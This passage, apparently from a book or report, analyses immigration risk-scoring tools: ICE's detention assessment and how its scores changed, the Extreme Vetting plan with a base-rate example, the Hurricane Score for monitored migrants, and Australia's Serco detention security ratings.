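An ICE officer checks the person's criminal and immigration records, interviews them and enters the answers. The software first checks whether the law requires detention and whether the person has special vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy, serious illness or sole care of a child. It then calculates a public safety score, mostly from criminal records, and a flight score, mostly from the interview. Ties such as a family or a settled address lower the flight score.

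The software converts each score into a low, medium or high level and looks up the pair in a table. In 2012 there were four possible results: release under supervision, detain but offer bond, detain without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which gave no recommendation. If the result was to offer bond, the software added the two scores and multiplied the total by $1,000 to suggest an amount. A supervisor makes the final decision and must justify any override. The supervisor's screen shows the two levels, and viewing the factors behind them is optional.

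Evans and Koulish spent more than six years getting these rules, which ICE at first said it had no records of. They have put the released files online. They also asked for the data that justified each factor and its weight, but received none. In its guide, ICE says the method follows "current industry standard risk assessment techniques". The points may have been sensible guesses, but nothing in the files shows that anyone checked them against missed hearings or new crimes.

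For public safety, a recent conviction or a charge that led to the encounter with ICE adds points according to its severity: 2 for low, 4 for moderate, 6 for high and 7 for the highest. Some items have their own scores, and the table shows how the main ones changed.

| Public safety | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent traffic conviction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Recent drug possession conviction (except marijuana) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
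| Charge for drink-driving or domestic violence | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Suspected gang affiliation | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| **Low level** | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| **Medium level** | 5 to 11 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| **High level** | 12 or more | 9 or more | 9 or more |

The flight score changed more. A "voluntary return" in this table means officials sent the person back across the border without a formal removal order.

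| Flight risk | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with immediate family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at one address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| US citizen spouse or child | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Owns property or considerable assets | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Has a lawyer | −1 | −1 | Not counted |
| Has permission to work | −1 | −1 | Not counted |
| Fled or avoided removal before | +1 | +2 | Not counted |
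| Three or more voluntary returns | +5 | +5 | Not counted |
| Abused a visa or visa waiver | Not counted | Not counted | +7 |
| Entered without authorisation after 1 January 2014 | Not counted | Not counted | +14 |
| **Low level** | −5 or lower | −2 or lower | 1 or lower |
| **Medium level** | −4 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 8 |
| **High level** | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 9 or higher |

ICE also rewrote the table that combines the two levels. These are the recommendations for people who had no final removal order, no special vulnerability and no legal ground for compulsory detention. "Bond" means detention with an offer of bond, and "detain" means detention without one.

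| Public safety | Flight risk | 2012 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
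| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

Some changes made the tool more lenient. The 2014 version gave family and a settled home more weight, lowered the severity of petty theft and recommended release for some people at medium flight risk. The 2015 version stopped counting ordinary traffic offences, which was an improvement because some states denied driving licences to residents who could not prove their immigration status. But the number of combinations that led to detention without bond rose from none in 2012 to two in 2014 and five in 2015.

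The rules treated people with a special vulnerability somewhat better, mostly leaving their cases to a supervisor. Figures from February 2013, about six months after the pilot began, show that ICE was still detaining 63% of the vulnerable people it was not legally required to hold.

### One person, scored three times

The example is a hypothetical person with no criminal record who lives with family, has spent at least six months at one address, has a US citizen child and has a lawyer. They entered the country without authorisation in March 2014, and no other factor applies. Because they entered after 2012, the first column shows what that year's rules would have produced.

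| | 2012 rules | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months at one address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| US citizen child | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Lawyer | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Entry in March 2014 | 0 | 0 | +14 |
| **Flight score** | **−5** | **−10** | **11** |
| Flight level | Low | Low | High |
| Public safety level | Low | Low | Low |
| Recommendation | Release | Release | Supervisor decides |

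Under the 2012 rules, this person barely qualifies for release. Without the lawyer, the score would be −4 and the case would go to a supervisor. Under the 2014 rules, the person qualifies by a wide margin. If ICE had arrested the person in December 2014, the tool would have recommended release. Three months later, the score would have been 21 points higher, although nothing about the person had changed.

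The entry date alone accounts for the high rating. If the same person had entered in December 2013, the 2015 rules would give a score of −3 and recommend release, even if the person had absconded before, because past absconding no longer counted. The ties that still counted, such as family and property, could lower a score by at most six points in total. The lowest possible score for someone who entered without authorisation after the cut-off was 8, a medium rating, so the tool could never recommend release for these people.

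The tool already measured people's roots directly, and ICE made those measures count for less. That weakens the reasonable case for scoring recent arrivals as more likely to disappear because they have had less time to put down roots. A fixed entry date is also a poor measure of recency. In October 2016, someone who had entered in January 2014 still received 14 points after nearly three years in the country, while someone who had entered in December 2013 received none.

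The date came from President Obama's enforcement priorities, announced in November 2014, which made people who had entered since the start of that year a priority for deportation. People who are a priority for deportation are not necessarily likely to flee. Evans and Koulish cite an analysis showing that the vast majority of newly arriving asylum seekers attend their first court hearings. The analysis could cover only people who were free to attend, and they may have posed a lower risk than those in detention. But the released files contain less evidence than this for the 14 points.

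### When fewer overrides become the goal

In February 2013, just after the national launch, supervisors overrode 25% of the tool's recommendations. The tool recommended detention without bond for 47% of people, and supervisors imposed it on 76%.

Some overrides exposed real errors in the tool. The largest group involved expedited removal, a fast procedure in which officers can order someone's removal without a court hearing. The tool was recommending bond for people in this procedure, and supervisors were changing the result to detention without bond. ICE corrected the rule later that year.

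The second-largest group involved drink-driving. Some field offices automatically detained anyone with a drink-driving offence, and others set a standard bond of $25,000. Under the tool's formula, the suggested bond for a single charge would have been about $7,000, before adjusting for flight points. These offices were following their own policies, which the tool's designers had told them they could keep. Their overrides therefore reflected each office's usual practice and were not evidence of whether the drivers were likely to reoffend or abscond.

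ICE did not distinguish between these two kinds of override. In January 2014 it told its field offices that the new scoring would bring the tool closer to the agency's priorities and to "the actual Detain/Release decisions" of the people using it. ICE expected supervisors to need fewer overrides as a result. Koulish and Evans report that ICE has said it judges how well the tool works by how often officers override it.

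In the notation used earlier, Y* is whether a released person would abscond or endanger others. An agency that tunes its tool to reduce overrides uses the supervisor's decision as Y. By this measure, the best possible tool predicts every supervisor's decision correctly. If supervisors detain too many people with minor drug convictions, a tool that repeats their mistake looks more accurate than one that recommends release. Canada's visitor visa model learned from officers' decisions through software, whereas ICE's staff adjusted their tool by hand, but both tools had officials' decisions as their target.

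ICE could also reduce overrides without changing who is detained. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, each has strong family ties and one recent conviction for drug possession. Under the 2012 rules, each scores 2 for public safety, so the tool recommends release. Supervisors detain 700 of them anyway and write an explanation for each. Under the 2014 rules, each scores 4, which is medium, and the tool leaves the decision to the supervisor. Supervisors detain the same 700 people, but these decisions are no longer overrides and need no explanation. The tool appears to have improved, but ICE has lost its best record of where supervisors were stricter than the rules.

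This kind of tuning also tends to push a tool in one direction. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments that ICE made between 2012 and 2016 under 19 versions of the software. In the version used after the 2012 election, officers disagreed with 33% of low public-safety ratings and 18% of high ones. By 2016 the figures were 20% and 2%. Disagreement with high ratings almost vanished, as expected once the tool recommended detention without bond for all of them. The remaining disagreement was mostly with low ratings, so further tuning to please officers would probably make the tool recommend release less often.

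Total disagreement with the tool rose from about 4% to almost 14% in the months before the 2016 presidential election, while the software stayed the same. That rise is hard to explain if officers disagreed with low ratings because the tool missed real dangers. A change in the mix of cases explains some of the gap between low and high ratings, but in Koulish and Calvo's model, officers' attitudes account for more than half of it. They also found a jump just after the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September 2016. Officers disagreed with 44% of low ratings the next day and 53% the day after, against an average of 26% over the 44 days studied. This evidence is weaker, since a typical day had only about 115 such cases and the effect in their model is barely statistically significant. But if an election can change the override rate, an agency that tunes its tool to that rate will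 make the score reflect politics.

### June 2017: the end of "release"

President Trump signed an executive order on immigration enforcement in January 2017, and the following month the Secretary of Homeland Security told officers to treat all immigration violations alike. On 5 June ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. A person at low risk on both scales could now get "supervisor to determine" at best. The Department of Homeland Security later confirmed, in a statement quoted by Defense One (2018), that it had removed the release recommendation so that ICE's processes would match the executive order.

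*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) reports that in the same update, ICE also changed the flight scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

Hausman, a political scientist and former immigration lawyer, measured the effect of this sudden change with a method called a regression discontinuity in time. It compares decisions made just before a date with those made just after it, allowing for any trend already under way. If nothing else relevant changed abruptly on that date, a sudden jump in the results must come from the update. A gradual shift in whom ICE arrested, or in officers' attitudes, would not produce a jump.

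After the update, ICE's releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%, so roughly 50 more people per 1,000 decisions stayed in detention.

The officers' behaviour helps explain the fall. Before the change, they overrode the tool's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode its detention recommendations. When the tool began recommending detention for many more people, they became only slightly more willing to disagree. Hausman also found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation, which offset part of the officers' small resistance.

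In one study that Hausman cites, US judges who used risk scores to set bail overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers follow such recommendations more closely because they answer to the managers who control the software, whereas judges are independent.

Officers were already rejecting most release recommendations, so removing them may not account for the whole drop. The cut in referrals probably contributed too, because it moved people from a category in which a supervisor could decide freely to one in which release required an override. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new flight scores from that of the new recommendations. His data also contained no demographic details, so he could not tell whether the drop was larger for some nationalities.

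### What the New York figures measure

The most striking figures about the tool come from ICE's New York City field office. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked ICE for the data in July 2018 and sued in December after hearing almost nothing. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), written for a second lawsuit, analyses the spreadsheets, which cover 20,433 decisions from January 2013 to September 2019.

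Three percentages describe people whom the tool rated low on both scales, and each measures something different:

- **40%** is the share whom ICE released outright up to 5 June 2017 (348 of 874).
- **47%** adds the 61 people for whom ICE set a bond in that period. Some of them may have stayed in detention because they could not pay, and the data do not show how many.
- **3%** is the share whom ICE released outright after that date (9 of 322). With bond included, it is 4%.

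The fair comparisons are therefore 40% with 3%, excluding bond, or 47% with 4%, including bond. Comparing 47% with 3% would count bond only before the change.

The average for the earlier period also obscures considerable variation within it. Hausman gives totals for each year and for the periods before and after 5 June 2017, so separate totals for the two parts of 2017 can be calculated by subtraction.

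| Low risk on both scales, New York | Cases | Tool recommended release | ICE released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 (37%) | 62 (41%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 179 (54%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 29 (23%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 31 (20%) |
| 6 June to December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 2 (3%) |

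In the first five months of 2017, the tool recommended release for nearly everyone in this group, but ICE released only a fifth of them. Supervisors must have overridden at least 117 of the 148 release recommendations. The release rate had halved from its 2016 level before anyone changed the software.

Koulish and Evans found the same sequence in the larger group of people with a low public safety rating and any level of flight risk. Supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for this group in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The override rate dropped quickly in June, when the new version of the tool stopped making the recommendations that supervisors had been rejecting.

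Hausman told the court that the change in the tool's recommendations had triggered the change in New York's decisions. But his table suggests that supervisors moved towards detention first, and the software then made their practice the default. His later study, which looks for a sudden break, is much better evidence that the update had an independent effect. Both can be true, because the software could have turned a sharp rise in detention into an almost universal rule and removed the need to justify it.

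The table also shows that the tool usually left the decision on low-risk people in New York to a supervisor. In 2018 it did so in 144 of 163 cases and recommended detention in only 19. Supervisors could have released the 144 people without overriding the tool, but they released at most five and chose to detain the rest. These figures contradict a common description of the tool. NYCLU writes that it "automatically recommends that all immigrants be detained", and Defense One described it in much the same way.

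### The lawsuit and the tool's later use

NYCLU's second lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, filed in February 2020, challenged the detention decisions themselves. NYCLU alleged that the New York office had stopped considering people individually. That year, the federal court in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction ordering the office to stop applying a no-release policy and to decide each case on its facts. The order covered only that field office, so it did not settle what the tool should measure or recommend elsewhere in the country.

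ICE kept using the tool, but unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 review by the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General. In the 2023 fiscal year, ICE skipped the assessment for 33% of the people it detained, down from 43% the year before. The New York office completed all of its assessments and the Denver office about a quarter. Officers in Houston said each office could "do things their way". The office that oversaw the tool closed in January 2017 and ICE never reassigned the job, so no office was responsible for it when ICE removed the release recommendation five months later.

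The Inspector General was mainly worried that ICE was letting dangerous people go. Over two years, ICE released 11,754 people whom the tool had recommended detaining, about 3% of all such recommendations. In a sample of these cases, 71% had no adequate explanation on file. That is a fair criticism, since the agency can't learn from overrides that nobody explained. But the review made no equivalent finding about people whom ICE detained without a good reason.

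It also accepted the tool's ratings without question. Of the 11,754 people, 11,608 had a high flight rating. If the score still weighted recent entry about as heavily as it did in 2015, that rating would mostly reflect when these people had arrived. Checking how many of them later missed a hearing would have tested both the releases and the tool.

ICE agreed to write a formal policy for the assessment and to put an office in charge of it. The Inspector General has since closed the recommendation about the policy, but still lists the one about the office as open.

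### A faulty measure or a policy choice?

A government may change its detention policy within the law, and software is a normal way to carry out a rule. On this view, the tool did not fail in 2015 or 2017. Voters had elected presidents with certain enforcement priorities, the agency translated those priorities into points and recommendations, and officers followed them. Hausman describes the 2017 update as a policy change that ICE implemented through its risk software. ICE was also fairly open about this inside the agency. Its 2015 guide listed each enforcement priority next to the tool's typical recommendation.

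The argument works best for the removal of "release". The tool still rated low-risk people low on both scales, but the new rules prevented it from recommending their release. No evidence about an individual could have changed this, which suggests that the agency had stopped treating release as a question of risk. The better objections are that the law requires an individual decision in these cases and that ICE made the change without announcing it, rather than that the tool predicted badly.

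In 2015, ICE still presented its flight score as a prediction but had replaced most of what went into it. A supervisor who saw "high flight risk" would reasonably have thought the person was likely to disappear, even though the rating might reflect only an entry date. If ICE had openly stated the criterion as "entered after 1 January 2014", a supervisor or judge could have asked whether that was a good reason to detain a parent with a settled home. This is objective misspecification, even though ICE chose the target deliberately, because the score did not match its stated purpose.

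The 2014 changes are the hardest to classify. ICE may have believed that experienced supervisors judged risk better than a new points system, and in some cases they probably did. But ICE raised the ratings for drug possession because supervisors were detaining people with such convictions, and Evans and Koulish found no sign that it had checked whether those people reoffended after release.

Evans and Koulish also argue that the public safety score was inflated from the start. A drink-driving charge added 7 points, as much as a murder charge, to the score used to decide whether to detain someone. Under the 2012 rules, it added only 2 points to the score used to decide how secure a facility the person needed. They take the lower figure to be the true measure of danger. That does not quite follow, because a drunk driver is much less dangerous in detention than on the road, and a person who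 commits domestic violence threatens a partner at home more than other detainees. The gap between the two scores could therefore be reasonable, but the files contain no evidence that 7 points correctly reflected the danger a drunk driver poses on the road.

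## Two US attempts to predict conduct: extreme vetting and the Hurricane Score

Besides the detention tool, ICE has pursued two projects to predict people's conduct with software. For the Extreme Vetting Initiative of 2017, the agency wanted a system to judge whether someone would contribute to American society or intended to commit a crime. No dataset records either of these. The 2019 Hurricane Score estimates whether someone will abscond from ICE's electronic monitoring programme. Absconding does leave a record, but it is unclear what ICE counts as absconding.

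### What ICE asked for in 2017

ICE took its targets from President Trump's first "travel ban" order, which in January 2017 told agencies to evaluate whether an applicant was likely to become a "positively contributing member of society" and whether they intended to commit criminal or terrorist acts. The order that replaced it in March dropped the first target but kept a version of the second, according to a letter from 56 civil society groups published by the Brennan Center (2017), a law and policy institute. ICE still included both in the objectives it gave software companies in June.

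ICE invited these companies to an industry day near Washington in July. IBM, Deloitte and LexisNexis were among those that attended, according to The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017). In its slides, *Industry Day* (2017), the agency asked for a system that would make "determinations via automation" and keep reviewing visitors' risk profiles after they entered the country. The system would draw on government databases and anything public on the internet, including social media.

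ICE did have a workload problem. It wrote in its list of requirements that one unit reviewed more than a million leads a year on possible visa violators and sent about 8,400 cases to field offices. It also had a screening system, PATRIOT, which gave each visa applicant a green or red light depending on whether DHS held potentially derogatory information about them. Officials could check that by searching the files, but they could not answer the new questions that way.

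ICE left much of the design to the companies. When one of them asked what "value-added information" the agency needed, ICE replied that it was seeking recommendations from industry (ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 18, 2017* (2017)). The next day it said that private companies already looked for outliers and causes of risk, and that it wanted to do the same for national security (ICE's *HSI Extreme Vetting Industry Day Q&A July 19, 2017* (2017)). But a credit card company can check its predictions against thousands of confirmed frauds, and ICE had nothing comparable to check against.

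### Two targets without data

American law does not define a "positively contributing member of society", as the 56 groups pointed out, so a developer would have had to choose a proxy such as income. Even a model that predicted income well would rate someone who gave up a job to care for a parent as contributing less. In the notation used earlier, Y would be income and nobody would have defined Y*.

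Terrorist intent is easier to define, but there are almost no labelled examples of it. Attacks are very rare, and arrests and watchlist entries partly reflect official suspicion. People can also hide or abandon their intent. Here too, no one can observe what refused applicants would have done. The groups expected developers to fall back on proxies such as the "tone" of social media posts. They also said that software struggled to tell whether a post was positive or negative, especially in languages other than English. Language models have since become much better at this, but the outcome data is still missing.

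On 16 November 2017, the same day as the groups' letter, 54 technology experts wrote to DHS that "no computational methods can provide reliable or objective assessments" of the traits in question. The objection holds for both targets. Deciding who contributes to society is a value judgment, so no assessment of it could be objective. There are too few cases of terrorism to predict it reliably. The groups also cited a 2009 report in which JASON, a panel of scientists who advise the US government, called it unreasonable to aim for models that predict specific rare events.

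### Why a 99% accurate test would still fail

Suppose ICE somehow had a test that was right 99% of the time for both dangerous and harmless people, and used it to screen 10 million people, 100 of whom were dangerous. The 100 is invented, but the 10 million is realistic, since ICE's slides list 35,000 to 50,000 visa applications a day, or roughly 9 to 12.5 million over 250 working days.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
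|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 | 100,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,902 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only about one flagged person in 1,000 is dangerous. The general formula is

P(dangerous given a flag) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the share of people who are dangerous (the base rate), s is the share of dangerous people whom the test flags, and f is the share of harmless people whom it flags. When b is tiny, even a small f produces far more false alarms than correct ones. For half of the flagged people to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 100,000. Overall accuracy is no guide here, because a test that flagged nobody would be right about 99.999% of people.

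The flagged people are about 100 times as likely to be dangerous as the average applicant, so it might be worthwhile to give them an extra check if it is quick and harmless. But there are 100,098 of them, about 12 times as many cases as the unit was sending to field offices. If investigators picked 10,000 of them at random, they would expect to find about 10 of the 100 dangerous people.

Nobody could confirm the 99% detection rate either, because even if the test flagged all 20 known attackers in a trial, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%.

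The base-rate argument is much weaker for ordinary crime, which ICE also wanted to predict. If 1% of the 10 million would commit a crime, the same test would flag 99,000 future offenders and 99,000 other people. The main difficulty would then be the label, because arrests are an uneven record of crime.

ICE also required the contractor to produce at least 10,000 investigative leads a year. The 56 groups took this as a sign that the agency cared more about quantity than quality. The number was not absurd, since the unit mainly dealt with overstays and other visa violations, which are far more common than terrorism. But because the minimum applied to leads sent out rather than violations confirmed, a contractor short of good leads could meet it with poor ones.

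### What ICE dropped in 2018 and what it kept

In May 2018 ICE dropped the requirement for machine learning and other automated prediction and said it would emphasise human oversight, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). The Brennan Center's *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018) describes this as the end of the plan to predict who would serve the national interest or commit a terrorist act.

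The agency's own explanation came out after EFF, a digital rights organisation, sued for the records. In an internal email, an ICE official attributed the change to "significant pushback", including from Congress. The published passage does not mention any doubt within ICE about whether prediction would work, so the experts' letter may have mattered mainly as part of the political pressure.

ICE kept the programme but changed what it was buying. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, mistook this for a full cancellation and welcomed it (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program* (2018)). Sharma (2019) reports that ICE turned the request for software into a labour contract and awarded it to General Dynamics in August 2018 for $113 million, though records EFF obtained put the value at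 about $101 million. The work continued under President Biden, with a remit to search online for "derogatory information" about visa applicants and visitors.

ICE's decision to drop automated prediction was a more important change than renaming the program Visa Lifecycle Vetting, although EFF concludes that the new name appeared to be the only real change. CT Mirror reports that ICE was already using that name in November 2017, when an official was still asking for "risk-based matrices", so the two changes were separate. EFF is right, however, that "derogatory information" is vague enough to include criticism of the US government. Human analysts looking for rare threats face the same base rate as software.

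### How the Hurricane Score works

ICE lets some people live in the community while their immigration cases are pending, on condition that it can monitor them. Nearly 200,000 people were enrolled in this monitoring program in late 2024 (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024, *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*). ICE tracks them with GPS devices and a phone app, SmartLINK, which matches their faces and records their location. A private company, BI Inc., runs the monitoring.

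The Hurricane Score is meant to show which of these people are most likely to abscond. In its public inventory of AI uses, DHS's *Hurricane Score* (2025), the department explains that ICE built the model itself, using the records of people no longer in the programme, and put it into operation in February 2019. The model is "quasi-binomial", which makes it a close relative of logistic regression. In the usual form of such a model,

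log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the estimated probability of absconding, each x is a fact about the person and each b is a weight fitted to past cases. ICE reports the result as a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk. It does not appear to have published the weights or the cut-offs between scores.

The inventory lists sex and age among the model's variables. In an October 2024 letter, DHS's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, named three more: the number of violations, the time spent in the programme and whether the person has a travel document. It is unclear whether having a travel document raises or lowers the score. The document makes it easier for someone to leave the country, but it also makes it easier for ICE to deport them, which could give them more reason to disappear.

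Officers consider the score, along with other information, when they review a case and decide whether to tighten or relax monitoring. Hysen wrote that the score does not itself determine detention, deportation or surveillance. *Automating Deportation* (2024) describes a more automatic process, based on records that Mao, Shah and colleagues obtained through a lawsuit. The model appeared to run every week, and ICE received an alert whenever someone's score changed. If so, a rising score could draw an officer's attention to someone before any scheduled review.

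DHS acknowledges that a wrong score could lead to monitoring that is too strict or too lenient. It lists no way to appeal, saying that the law, operational limits or government guidance rule one out.

### What counts as absconding

Absconding is a far better target than those of extreme vetting. People in the programme can abscond, so ICE can observe whether they do. Absconding is also common enough for a model to learn from.

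But the published descriptions differ on what the model predicts. In the inventory, DHS uses "abscond" without defining it. Parvini and colleagues, citing Hysen's letter, report that the score estimates the risk that someone will fail to check in with ICE officers. Mao and colleagues describe absconding as not complying with the programme, which could cover many kinds of breach.

ICE's underlying objective is for people to attend their hearings and, if they lose, to report for removal. A person can miss a check-in because of a flat battery, a failed face match or a night in hospital and still attend every hearing. The public documents do not show whether ICE records such a person as an absconder, someone with a violation or neither.

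### How monitoring changes the record

The level of monitoring affects how many violations there are to record. In an invented example, 1,000 people must check in every week and another 1,000 every month. In each group, 30 people flee during the year. Everyone else has a 0.5% chance of missing each check-in by accident, and ICE records every miss as a violation.

| | Flee | Stay, but miss at least one check-in | Have a violation |
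|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly check-ins | 30 | 223 | 253 (25%) |
| Monthly check-ins | 30 | 57 | 87 (9%) |

The two groups are equally likely to flee, but people who check in weekly are almost three times as likely to have a violation. If ICE labels anyone who misses a check-in as an absconder, the model will associate weekly monitoring with absconding. Even if the label covers only people who really disappeared, closer monitoring can still raise a person's score, because the number of violations is an input.

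Mackler (2026) reports in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* that the level of monitoring was an input to the Hurricane Score. People under closer supervision therefore became more likely to get a high score, which could justify supervising them even more closely. This feedback loop is plausible, but whether it occurs depends on the model's weights. If the label is whether people actually disappear, a model given the monitoring level could learn to discount the extra violations that closer monitoring detects. Without the weights and the definition of the label, outsiders can't tell whether this input reduces or worsens the distortion.

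The training data may also overrepresent absconders, because the model was trained only on inactive cases, and people who comply for years while their cases continue are still active. Suppose that, of 1,000 people enrolled, 100 abscond, 300 leave when their cases end and 600 are still enrolled and complying. Absconders make up 25% of the inactive cases but only 10% of everyone enrolled. The 10% could rise if some of the 600 abscond later, but the model was trained on none of their records. Mao and colleagues report that people find it hard to get out of the programme even after years of compliance, which would widen the gap. Statisticians have standard methods for handling unfinished cases, but DHS does not mention using them.

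The people in the programme may also change. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2018) cites a budget document in which ICE planned to prioritise people at the highest risk of flight for monitoring. A model trained on such people may be less accurate for a broader group. In November 2024 the chairman of BI's parent company told investors that the programme could grow from 182,500 people to several hundred thousand or even millions.

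ICE could test the score by publishing how many people at each level later missed a hearing or failed to appear for removal. The inventory states that ICE tested the model before deployment and monitors it, but gives no results.

### Whether ICE still uses it

DHS left the score out of its public inventory for years, and Mao and colleagues could not find it there in 2024. The 2025 inventory lists it as deployed and "high-impact", a federal category that brings extra safeguards. In August 2026 Mackler described it as "previously used", but gave no end date or source and later referred to it in the present tense. ICE does not appear to have announced retiring the score, so it was probably still using it in late 2026, though no official document from that period confirms this.

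## Australia's detention security ratings: bad records and no way to correct them

Serco, the company that took over Australia's immigration detention centres in 2009, designed the Security Risk Assessment Tool, which rates the risk that a detainee will escape, become violent or cause other trouble in custody. Serco also wrote many of the reports the tool relied on and used the ratings to manage detainees. In the United States, by contrast, ICE built the Hurricane Score itself, though a private company monitors the people whom the score ranks.

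Most of the faults described so far concern Y, the recorded outcome that a system predicts. In Australia, X, the information about the people being rated, was often wrong too. It was false, out of date or about somebody else's conduct, so even a perfect formula would have given these people the wrong score.

### What goes into a rating and what it changes

Serco introduced the tool in 2012, after reviews criticised its earlier risk assessments, and a second version in November 2015, according to *The private harms of detention* (2024), a journal article on the use of force by Serco's officers. The Australian Border Force, which oversees the centres, described the method to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. The tool counts recorded incidents under six headings: contraband, demonstrations, self-harm, escape, aggression and violence, and criminal profile. It weights each heading, and staff add any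 relevant history and their own assessment. The result is a rating of low, medium, high or extreme.

Serco gave each detainee a placement rating and an escort rating, and reviewed both monthly. Nobody tells detainees their ratings. The placement rating influences which compound the person lives in, and the escort rating influences whether officers use handcuffs on trips to a hospital or court. Some detainees have skipped medical appointments to avoid the handcuffs.

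Unlike the American detention score, the tool does not recommend whether to detain someone. The Department of Home Affairs uses its own Community Protection Assessment Tool for that. That tool rates matters such as identity, criminality and behaviour green, amber or red, then recommends detention or a place in the community.

On 15 November 2023, 77.2% of the 928 people in detention had a high or extreme placement rating and 80.5% had a high or extreme escort rating, according to figures released by the Department of Home Affairs. Criminal histories may partly explain these ratings, since 777 of the 872 people in the centres at the end of that year had one. But a past offence does not show that someone will escape or attack people in custody. A scale that puts about four in five people in its top two levels also gives staff little help in deciding whom to watch.

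### Why newcomers started as "high"

In 2015 the department told Serco to treat any single adult as high risk for the first 30 days unless a physical impediment would stop them overpowering their escorts or running away. Serco had argued for broader risk categories because, between January 2010 and August 2015, most detainees who escaped in their first 30 days had a low rating.

That statistic does not show that the ratings were failing. Suppose 10,000 people arrive, 9,000 with a low or medium rating and 1,000 with a high one. If 14 people from the larger group and 8 from the smaller group escape, the larger group accounts for 64% of escapes, but a person with a high rating is still five times as likely to escape. Rating everyone high to stop those 14 escapes would also mean handcuffing 8,986 people who would not have escaped. The real scale is similar, as the Australian Human Rights Commission,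 a public body that investigates complaints against the government, calculated that early escapes by people with low or medium ratings amounted to less than 0.15% of everyone detained.

The department later shortened the period to 28 days and stopped applying the default where staff knew enough about the person. Newcomers whom staff know nothing about still get a high rating, so the rating reflects missing information as much as risk.

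### Incidents that count against the wrong person

The Border Force says that an assessment captures every incident a detainee is involved in, whether as alleged offender, alleged victim or in some other capacity. Griffith Criminology Institute's *Improving Risk Assessments of Immigration Detainees*, a review that the Border Force commissioned, shows how much this matters. From January to October 2018, the centres recorded 18,926 incidents, in which detainees took part 21,498 times:

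| Recorded role | Times | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged offender | 4,723 | 22% |
| Alleged victim | 1,027 | 5% |
| Other involvement | 15,748 | 73% |

If a tool counted every recorded involvement in an incident, most of what it counted would not be alleged offences. The Border Force has not explained how much weight each role gets. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that staff had recorded some victims and witnesses as offenders, so even a tool that counted only offenders would include errors.

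Planned use of force, which includes handcuffing someone for an escort, was the largest category of incident and had the most "alleged offenders". The Griffith researchers point out that these incidents have no offender, because Serco's staff decide to use the force. Reporting them could create a feedback loop in which a high rating leads to handcuffing, the handcuffing is reported as an incident, and the report supports another high rating. However, planned force is not one of the tool's six headings, so it is unclear whether these reports raise a score.

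Some of the headings also mix very different conduct. *The private harms of detention* draws together findings by the Commission and the Ombudsman:

- Swearing and shouting went under the same indicator as physical aggression, so bad language alone could contribute to a high rating.
- A violent criminal record always produced a high rating, however long ago the offence and whatever the person had done since. Some ratings gave disproportionate weight to offences committed 15 or 20 years earlier.
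- The tool linked certain convictions to types of risk automatically, so it could treat someone as connected to organised crime without any facts to support this.

The tool fixed the importance of past violence and verbal abuse without evidence of how often they led to violence or escape in detention, although past violence is reasonable to consider and verbal abuse sometimes precedes an assault. Taking part in a demonstration, even a peaceful one, can also raise a rating. Self-harm is one of the six headings, although a person who self-harms may need treatment rather than a more secure compound.

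Staff could also override the result. They appear to have done so for one man, Mr CE, because he was Vietnamese and other Vietnamese detainees had tried to escape. In his case, staff rather than the formula used a group characteristic in place of individual conduct.

### Mr VA's charges

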